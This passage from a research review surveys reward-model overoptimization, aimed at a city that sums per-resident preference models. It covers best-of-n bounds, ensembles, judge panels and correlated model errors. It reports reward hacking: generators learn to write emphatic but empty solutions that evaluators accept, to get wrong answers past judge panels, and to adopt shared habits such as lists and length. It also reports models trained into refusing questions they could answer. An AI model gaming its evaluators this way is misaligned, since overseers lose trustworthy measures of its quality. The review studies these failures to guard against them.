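The first limit, K, applies even to a system with access to every response's true value, because a small divergence budget restricts how far it can shift its choices. The second limit comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average, and the data give no reason to expect any response outside them to be better than average. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that comes close to the bound by comparing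 every pair among about √(2M) responses. These comparisons reveal the full ranking of those responses, and the system then picks the best relevant one.

The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they searched up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any number of responses. Across ten proxies of the smallest size, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve explained 98.9% for the middle size and 97.2% for the largest. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, this curve still explained about 95% or more for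 the two smaller sizes.

The evidence strongly supports slow growth but does not establish the exact formula. For the smallest proxies, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment measured the peak's height but not its location, so the advice to let K grow in step with log(pM) rests on the theory. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

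### What ten answers per resident can support

The table applies the bound with p = 0.01, an illustrative value. The third column gives each budget as the size of a best-of-n search.

| Comparisons | Largest useful budget (nats) | Drafts searched | Most that real reward can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | about 2 | 0.60σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | about 550 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | about 5,400 | 3.90σ |
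| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | about 54,000 | 4.45σ |

Each tenfold increase in the size of a large dataset adds only 2.3 nats to the budget. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises residents' maximum possible gain by 37%.

The first two rows correspond to one resident's ten answers and the pooled answers of all 1,000. If each resident's preferences combine a part common to everyone with a personal part, the pooled answers can support a search of several hundred drafts scored on the common part, while ten answers support almost no search on the personal part. This is an inference from results about single models. Aouad and colleagues did not study per-person models, and real answers do not divide neatly between the two parts.

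The inference is probably too pessimistic about the personal part. The theorem assumes that the values of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A shared basis removes this restriction, which is why PReF could improve its responses after only ten answers.

The inference is probably too optimistic for the common part. The theorem assumes that labels reflect true values, apart from independent noise. Biased clicks violate this assumption, and collecting more of them does not help, so the city should not treat the table's budgets as safe.

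A sum of the scores depends mostly on what residents have in common, about which the models have the most evidence. The minimum can instead depend on one resident's score, and so on the part of the model specific to that resident, which is based on ten answers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The city could also keep its models and choose more cautiously among the drafts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of responses that look unusual. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the generator. When this network predicts the features badly, the response is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score.

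They tested this on questions with checkable answers, so they didn't need a gold model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
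| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The second network was trained only on school maths, yet the penalty also helped on the other two tasks. Ignoring the reward model worked best on those two tasks, which reflects the weakness of that reward model as much as the strength of the penalty.

This penalty could catch some shared errors that a penalty on disagreement would miss, since a strange draft may look unfamiliar even when all 1,000 models overrate it. If the models share a backbone, a single second network could serve them all. The penalty would not catch a shared error on a familiar kind of draft, such as a long one with tidy headings. It might also lower the scores of good drafts because they are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that language models seldom produce responses reflecting traditional values, so a draft written for residents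 who hold those values could lose points.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a related method, a modified best-of-n that stays closer to what the generator normally produces. The paper proves that the method's performance does not worsen as n grows, which ordinary best-of-n cannot guarantee. Like Hsu and colleagues' Best-of-Tails, the method uses no human judgements when it chooses an output, so it cannot detect when all the models score an output too highly.

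### Using real judgements to limit the search

Two other methods use a sample of true rewards to decide how hard to search. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their approach hedging. One version chooses the best value of n, the number of candidates. Another, soft best-of-n, picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which more optimization stops improving the true reward.

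They tested hedging on general instructions, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and small proxies trained on a gold model's labels. When quality under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. In some runs, selecting by the proxy lowered quality from the start, and the best setting was to pick a response at random. In a few others, quality fell or stayed flat before rising at larger n, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later gains.

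Tail calibration, from Gui and colleagues, checks whether the top-ranked responses are better than average. If they are not, it caps n, the number of responses sampled. The researchers chose each cap on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. In the six code-generation cases that failed the check, the caps raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A soft selection rule did about equally well in those six cases. Across all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the caps' average gain was 0.85 points, because most combinations needed no cap.

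If the true rewards came from residents, both methods would detect an error the models share, because they compare the score with something outside the models. They would then search less, which limits the damage but does not correct the faulty ranking. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger AI judge could supply the true rewards, but the methods would then miss any error the judge shared with the residents' models.

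The check must also cover searches as large as the one the city will use, since ratings of 32 drafts per question could not show that a search over 1,000 is safe. For a range of past questions, the city could ask residents to rate only the winners of searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts. If the models' total rose from one winner to the next while the residents' own ratings fell, the city would know to use the smaller search.

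## Experiments that optimize several models together

Several research groups have each trained a few reward models, called an ensemble, and optimized their combined score. This is a small version of what the city does with its 1,000 models. The best-known studies differ on how well ensembles prevent overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ways of combining the scores practically eliminate it in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce it but leave failures that all the members share.

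### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same 46,000 comparisons. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

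The experiments combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean. In searches of up to 12,500 responses, real quality never declined under the two more cautious rules, the lowest score and the variance penalty. Under the mean, it did not decline with clean labels but eventually fell with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a decline only when combined with a KL penalty, but the penalty needed was only a twentieth of that for a single model.

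Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. A third task rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. The models in a "fine-tune ensemble" share one pretrained network, while those in a "pretrain ensemble" each have their own.

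| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | From the gold model | From people, on two of three tasks |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same labels, and a separate language model |
| Largest best-of-n search | 12,500 | 64 |
| Outcome of reinforcement learning | No decline with cautious rules and a small KL penalty | Declines are rarer, but members share bad habits |

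Coste and colleagues may have been more optimistic because of their labels and judge. Diversity can't be the reason, because their ensemble members were the less diverse ones. In a gold-model experiment, only departures from the gold model count as errors, and many of those come from chance differences in the members' training. With human labels, all the members can learn the same real mistake, and a judge that wasn't trained on those labels may detect it.

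The amount of reward hacking Eisenstein and colleagues detected depended on the judge. Their main judge was trained on the same labels as the ensembles. They also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those labels. Its judgments showed more reward hacking in the generators trained by reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as the generators moved away from their starting point.

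The two studies' findings are also more alike than their summaries suggest. Both found that ensembles did better than single models in best-of-n, and Eisenstein and colleagues searched far fewer responses. Eisenstein and colleagues saw outright declines under reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues' cautious rules did not prevent declines on their own either.

When Coste and colleagues trained a generator on the mean of five models with noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The generator trained on the mean was evidently finding outputs that some models overrated and others did not, so the cautious rules apparently removed errors that the models did not all share. The city's sum of 1,000 models would already remove most errors of this kind, so the success of cautious rules with five models is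 weak evidence that they would help the city.

### What different pretraining buys

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models for a given task performed almost equally well on ordinary comparisons. The largest ones identified the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation across models of only 0.8 points. The models differed more when used to find the highest-scoring summary. Given the same 64 summaries, two of these models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% if they did not.

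Their published scores allow a rough estimate, which the paper does not make, of where the differences come from. On average, a large model scored its own choice from 64 summaries 2.21 points above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave that choice 89% of the gain, and models with different pretraining gave it 76%. Both percentages are almost the same when the choice is from 2 summaries instead of 64, as the Gaussian theory predicts. Under that theory, about 11% of the variance in a model's scores comes from its fine-tuning seed, 13% comes from its pretraining seed, and 76% is shared by all the models. The shared part includes both real quality and shared error.

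An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining leaves the 13% unchanged, while five models with different pretraining cut it to 2.6%. The next table shows how much this helped in best-of-n with the largest models. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the main judge scored the chosen response above one from the unoptimized generator. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

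| Task | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

By the same estimate, the pretraining seed accounts for only 8% of the variance for replies, which fits the smaller benefit there. PaLM 2's judgments also favored the pretrain ensembles' summaries, but they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on replies.

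Cautious rules for combining the models added little here. With the largest pretrain ensembles on summaries, the mean reached a win rate of 90.0%, compared with 89.5% for a disagreement penalty, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. With the smallest models on the same task, the penalty raised the win rate slightly, from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Pretraining diversity mattered most when small reward models met strong optimization. The main judge gave these average scores to assistant replies after reinforcement learning against the smallest models:

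| Weight on the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the single model, the fine-tune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble scored almost the same. As the penalty weakened, the single model's score collapsed first, then the fine-tune ensemble's, while the pretrain ensemble lost about a third of its score. With the largest reward models, both kinds of ensemble kept improving down to the weakest penalty tested, at least by this judge's scores.

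This strengthens the case for the city to build residents' models on more than one backbone. With 200 residents on each of five networks, the variance of the errors particular to a network would fall to a fifth, if those errors are independent across networks. The city could avoid pretraining by starting from different developers' existing networks, which probably differ by more than a random seed. It should assign residents to networks at random, because otherwise one network's mistakes might all fall on one neighbourhood.

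### Habits that every model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the trained generators' outputs and found five patterns that their ensembles had failed to prevent. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original. On the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

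The paper's explanation is that an ensemble's members tend to disagree on borderline examples similar to their training data, but may all be confidently wrong on examples far from it. Optimization moves a generator's outputs away from the borderline and into regions where the models extrapolate in the same way.

This can happen with summary length. In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Suppose five models learn from this to add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every extra 100 characters, but readers stop wanting more length after the first extra 100. The training data had no summaries long enough to teach the models that.

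| Extra characters | Mean score | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.50 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 9.29 | 9.00 |

Disagreement grows with length, but the scores grow faster, so all three rules keep favouring longer summaries. Models of different residents would behave the same way if each resident's choices leaned slightly towards longer drafts.

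The lists are harder to explain. They were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies, so the labels don't obviously favor them. The five networks were pretrained on different samples of the same web text, and they shared an architecture and a set of human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues don't attribute the lists to any of these factors.

Generators trained separately against three of the five models showed the habit at a rate of about 50%, as did the generator trained against the ensemble. Optimizing a sum can therefore produce an error that only a majority of its models strongly reward.

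On the factual-consistency task, ensembles did little better than single models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model rewarded short summaries, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. A council's statement could similarly exploit its residents' models by leaving out any commitment that one of them would score poorly.

### Grading with the other half of the data

The members of these ensembles all learned from the same comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead split a set of human comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. They then optimized a generator against one model and graded it with the other. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

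Early in training, the two models' scores agreed closely. Later, the grading model's score fell below the other's. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones, but a gap eventually appeared in every case.

The gap doesn't measure the error the two models share. In the earlier notation, the optimized model's score is u + c + e₁ and the grading model's is u + c + e₂. Optimization selects for a large e₁ but not for a large e₂, so the shared error c cancels and the difference between the scores is roughly e₁. Bai and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the two models might fail together.

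Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two models also had the same pretraining data, which would make the gap too small. Their results on summaries suggest by how much. Graders with the same pretraining as the model that chose the summaries did not confirm 11% of the gain it measured, while graders with different pretraining did not confirm 24%. The graders with the same pretraining therefore missed more than half of the overstatement that the more independent ones detected, and even the more independent ones were trained on the same labels.

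Two models trained on separate data are closer to the city's case than five trained on identical data. However, each half of the data pooled the choices of many crowdworkers, so both models learned a crowd's typical taste rather than one person's. Bai and colleagues don't say they split the data by worker, so some workers may have contributed to both halves. They also optimized one model at a time, so the test shows how far one model's errors carry over to the other, but not what happens when their sum is optimized.

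In the same project, crowdworkers compared successive versions of the generator. They reported a real improvement, but it did not match the preference models' predictions. Bai and colleagues then collected new comparisons of responses from their latest generators and retrained the preference models on a mixture of old and new data. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the generator trained on the mixture. New comparisons of high-scoring responses can correct errors that all the existing models share, whereas a second model trained on old comparisons cannot. Predicting people's choices also became harder, with the retrained model correct 74% of the time on the original kind of response but only 67% of the time on the newest.

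### Panels from different developers

Reward models and AI judges from different developers differ in architecture, pretraining and often labels, so a panel of them should be more diverse than any ensemble built by varying random seeds. Afrin and Shihab tested how diverse such a panel is, using two DeBERTa models, one Gemma and one Mistral as judges. A held-out Llama-based model estimated true quality. The four judges were equivalent to 1.56 independent judges on responses from one small generator and 1.49 on responses from another.

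Those figures imply an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56, by the formula for the effective number of models. If further judges were equally correlated, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. The true effective number may be somewhat higher, because any independent noise in the held-out model looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

In best-of-32, using these four judges instead of one still reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The shortfall from the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Because the researchers tried only one panel of four, these comparisons can't separate the effect of the number of judges from the effect of which judges were used.

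A second audit avoided this by running all 31 possible panels of five judges on school maths problems, where an answer is right or wrong. On average, five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They cut overstatement by 0.107, a much clearer effect. In the largest panel and the largest search, the results for different rules were as follows:

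| Rule for combining five judges | Correct answers chosen from 32 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| A model of hidden shared influences (CARE) | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on error covariance | 10.8% |

No rule differed reliably from the plain mean. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer on about 37% of the problems, and the choice of rule closed almost none of the gap to that figure. This agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' results and with the theory. However, only 3% of the generator's attempts were correct and there were just 120 test problems, so a modest advantage for one rule could have gone undetected.

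### Training against a panel

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested much stronger optimization than best-of-32, which is a mild search. Rentschler and Roberts asked an AI evaluator whether each solution to a school maths problem was correct, and rewarded the generator according to the probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% without an answer key, almost exactly as it did when they trained with the true answers. But when they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to write formulaic solutions with emphatic claims that they were correct.

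The researchers then replaced the single evaluator with four: the generator itself, which kept changing as it learned, and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted.

This happened even though the reward was the average logarithm of the four probabilities, which gives a single low probability more influence than a plain average does. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is 0.75, but averaging logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.31. One low probability would therefore have held the reward down, so most of the evaluators must have been susceptible to similar persuasion.

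Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator the true answer on 10% of problems kept accuracy stable, and that 1% worked nearly as well. They used a single evaluator and problems with one right answer, but the result still suggests that a little outside evidence during training can keep accuracy stable when three additional evaluators could not. A city would have to get its evidence from residents' votes, which are noisier than an answer key and less informative about the next draft.

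In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen model on the verdicts of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge. The panel used the strictest rule, accepting an answer only if all three judges accepted it. The model answered school maths problems without showing its work, which kept its accuracy near 20%. After training, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy did not change.

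A fourth judge, a larger Qwen model not used in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to accepting 85%. So the generator had become better at producing wrong answers that look right to language models in general, not just ones that exploit a separate weakness in each of the three judges. When Zhou trained a generator against its own judgement alone, 255 wrong answers became acceptable to all three families, including 117 that none of them had accepted before.

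The damage was smaller when there was less room for error. The judge overstated the generator's accuracy by 74 percentage points when the generator answered without reasoning, but by only 9 when the generator could reason step by step and got about 84% of answers right. Training also did not always cause inflation. When a Gemma generator was trained on its own judgements, two of five runs showed none.

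Zhou's remedy made the judge write down its own answer before using the generator's. In one test, a judge told only to check the work accepted 72% of the wrong answers, and committing to an answer first reduced this to 1.2%. The judge could solve most of these problems itself, but seeing a plausible answer had swayed it. A preference can't be worked out independently in this way. A resident's model could list what the resident wants from a traffic statement before it sees any drafts, but the list would come from the same imperfect model. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

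Unlike best-of-n, training lets a generator generalize from the verdicts it receives, so a judge's errors can spread to new questions. Yue and Vance, whose majority vote of five judges trained models to refuse questions they could answer, measured which errors spread this way. Mistaken approvals of particular wrong answers hardly spread. On the training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

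When judges often rejected correct answers to one kind of question, training on their verdicts spread and amplified the error. At a strict setting, four judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former states. The Llama models trained on their verdicts refused 89% to 98% of the former-state questions they could answer before training. In a controlled version, rejecting twelve correct answers among 750 training questions raised the refusal rate on new former-state questions from 5% to 90%. If preference models behave similarly, a mild shared bias against one recognizable type of draft could lead a trained generator to stop writing that type altogether, while errors about single drafts would mostly not spread to others.

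### Models trained on different people's labels

A brief search found no experiment that strongly optimizes a sum or vote of models trained on different people's labels and then checks the winning output against those people's preferences. The closest experiments each lack part of this test. Barreto and colleagues searched up to 40 responses, but for one simulated user at a time. Bakker and colleagues combined predictions for several real people, but chose among only 16 statements. Freedman's simulated jury voted on a fixed set of answers, with no generator optimized to win its votes.

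*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that individual models have an advantage because a model fitted to pooled preferences is especially easy to exploit. The pooled model averages contradictory signals and cannot tell unanimous approval from an even split. Separate models keep that information, but a system that adds up their scores discards it and gives the optimizer only the total. The paper does not test its claim by optimizing personal models together.

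Researchers commonly sum the scores of models that judge different qualities rather than different people's preferences. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum can lead a generator into shortcuts even if every model's scores are valid, because very different sets of scores can have the same total. Bai and colleagues had a related problem when they trained an assistant for helpfulness and harmlessness at once. Harmlessness was easier to learn, and early versions of the assistant recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A city's generator might likewise learn a formula that pleases the residents who are easiest to please and never find drafts that would serve the rest.

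The ensemble results probably overstate how much chance errors in fitting and individual labellers' quirks would matter in the city's case, because these would mostly average out over 1,000 separately trained models. But most of the ensembles had members with full-sized training sets and their own adjustable networks. In a low-rank system, the residents' models could easily judge an unfamiliar draft more similarly than the members of a fine-tune ensemble would, even when the residents disagree about nearly everything.

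## Measurements of how strongly models' errors correlate

The city would like to know how strongly the errors of its residents' models correlate before it optimizes the models' sum or vote. Researchers have measured this for language models in general by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. This is simple when the answers are known, but harder when the right answer is one person's opinion.

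### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It covers 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, with over 12,000 questions on each. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

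Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted agreement only on questions both models got wrong. More accurate models still made more similar mistakes. The regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of their joint errors on Helm, and on 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

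Random choice sets a low baseline, however. If three quarters of the wrong answers to each question went to one tempting option, two models choosing independently would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong, close to the Helm average. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any finding of excess agreement depends on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions are sampled. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's error rate and for how tempting particular wrong options are. Kim and colleagues note that a wrong answer can be nearly right and that accurate models may prefer such answers, which could explain some of the rise in agreement with accuracy.

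A strict baseline helps to find out why models agree, but the reason hardly matters for the city's total or for a vote. An option that misleads every model produces a shared error, whether the cause is the models' common training or the option itself. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

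### Nine judges and 51 joint failures

Agreement between pairs of models does not directly measure how often a whole panel fails at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. Kohli then coded each model's errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, and computed the correlation between every pair of models.

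The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of models, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, and about one in eleven of their unanimous verdicts was wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

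Some items are harder than others, which would make errors coincide even among unrelated judges. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty of this kind explains only a small part of it. Judges from the same family had barely more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all of judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

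Kohli also used RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one of each pair is known to be better. Comparing paired responses is closer to what a preference model does. The results were similar, with an average correlation of 0.44 and 1.99 effective judges out of nine.

People's errors correlated less on the sentence tasks. Across three datasets, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli estimated this by drawing labels at random from each item's pool, not by following individual people, and the right answer was defined as the majority label in that same pool.

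The format of a test can also produce shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models on multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern depended on which letter marked the correct option. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Much of it came from one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Preference tests can have the same flaw. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the response labelled A.

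### Errors with a size and a direction

Scores are numbers, so the closest analogue to the city's problem is a numerical estimate, whose error has a size and a direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models 529 questions requiring rough estimates of quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten, so guessing a million when the truth is 10,000 is an error of +2. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so they could separate its average error on that question from the scatter of single answers around that average.

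The average error on each question accounted for 91% of a typical model's error variance, and the scatter among its answers to the same question accounted for the rest. Teams of 30 answers from one model therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single answer. The scatter of one answer was unrelated to that of another, so the answers' errors correlated only because each question shifted all of them in the same direction. Similarly, the shared error c(a) is a fixed amount on any one draft and appears as a correlation only across many drafts.

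Different models also erred in the same direction on the same questions. All 15 models' estimates were skewed towards about a million, too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. After removing this trend, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They point out that such a correlation does not show its cause, which could be similar training text, misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. Their audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible mistakes, too few to be the main cause of the correlation.

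Two attempted remedies did not remove the shared part of the errors. Correcting the models' answers with a straight line fitted to questions with known answers removed their overall bias but not their errors on particular questions. Letting the models debate for three rounds shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93%, but the average error on each question stayed the same and accuracy hardly improved.

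In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the signed errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability of yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers the models may have seen in training made little difference. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro puts the three at about 1.3 effective forecasters, but the formula gives 1.2 for three forecasters and 1.3 for an unlimited number.

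These correlations overstate what the models have in common, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give an average of 65% to those that do and 35% to those that don't, with independent scatter around those averages (a standard deviation of 20 points). They would be about as accurate as the best of the three models, and their errors would correlate at 0.75 just because they were predicting the same events. More scatter would lower that figure, so we can't tell from the observed average of 0.77 how much of the error is peculiar to language models. Spiro contrasts that average with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier work measured errors in the same way.

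### When the truth is one person's view

The same difficulty is worse for preferences. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. These ratings have no official answer, so the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and treated their own ratings as the truth. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65. But as with a panel's ratings of drafts, any noise in the hand ratings looks like an error the models share. Kohli's majority labels have a similar weakness. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine judges who side with the 45 are all counted as wrong. Kohli partly addresses this by looking at the 179 items on which at least 80 people agreed. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on those items.

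The city would compare each resident's model with that resident's own answers, which also contain noise, as the retest in Park and colleagues' study showed. This noise has the opposite effect because it is independent from one resident to the next. The table shows what a researcher would measure if the noise in the human answers had the same variance as the models' errors and were independent of them.

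| Actual correlation between two models' errors | Measured against one shared human rating | Measured against each resident's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Correlations from studies with different kinds of human labels are not comparable until someone has estimated the noise in those labels, for instance by asking people the same question twice. If each resident's model is scored against separate answers, using the covariance between residents' errors avoids this problem, because independent noise inflates the variance of each model's apparent error but does not change the covariance. The average covariance also determines how much error remains in the city's total after the residents' independent errors average out.

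Covariance is also the better measure because a low correlation can simply mean that the models capture little about the individuals. Suppose all 1,000 models give every draft the same score, so they miss everything particular to their residents. If the residents' tastes vary around the population average with variance 0.75 and the shared error has variance 0.25, each model's error has variance 1, and two residents' errors correlate at only 0.25. If better data then lets every model capture its resident's taste perfectly but leaves the shared error unchanged, the correlation rises to 1. The covariance stays at 0.25, and the total contains as much error as before.

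Existing models of individuals may be close to that first case. In Peng and colleagues' studies of digital twins, the twins' answers correlated with their own humans' answers at 0.20 on average and were only modestly more accurate than the underlying language model's. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested simulated respondents on 164 survey outcomes. They were right 74.8% of the time with a full description of the person and 73.4% with no description, while random answers scored 62.9%. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews several studies with similar results, including the finding that twins vary less than the people they represent. Peng and colleagues also measured the gap between the average twin and the average person, which is closer to what the city needs than any of these correlations.

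The other measurements compare different networks on a question with one answer, whereas the city would probably use one network with different people's data. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's results, errors correlated at 0.91 between single answers from one model and at 0.59 between answers from different models, which hints at how much correlation a shared network adds. But repeated answers from one model contain no information about different people, so the 0.91 figure does not apply directly to residents' models.

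### What preference models inherit from their backbone

Christian and colleagues show more directly how a common backbone can affect reward models' scores. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

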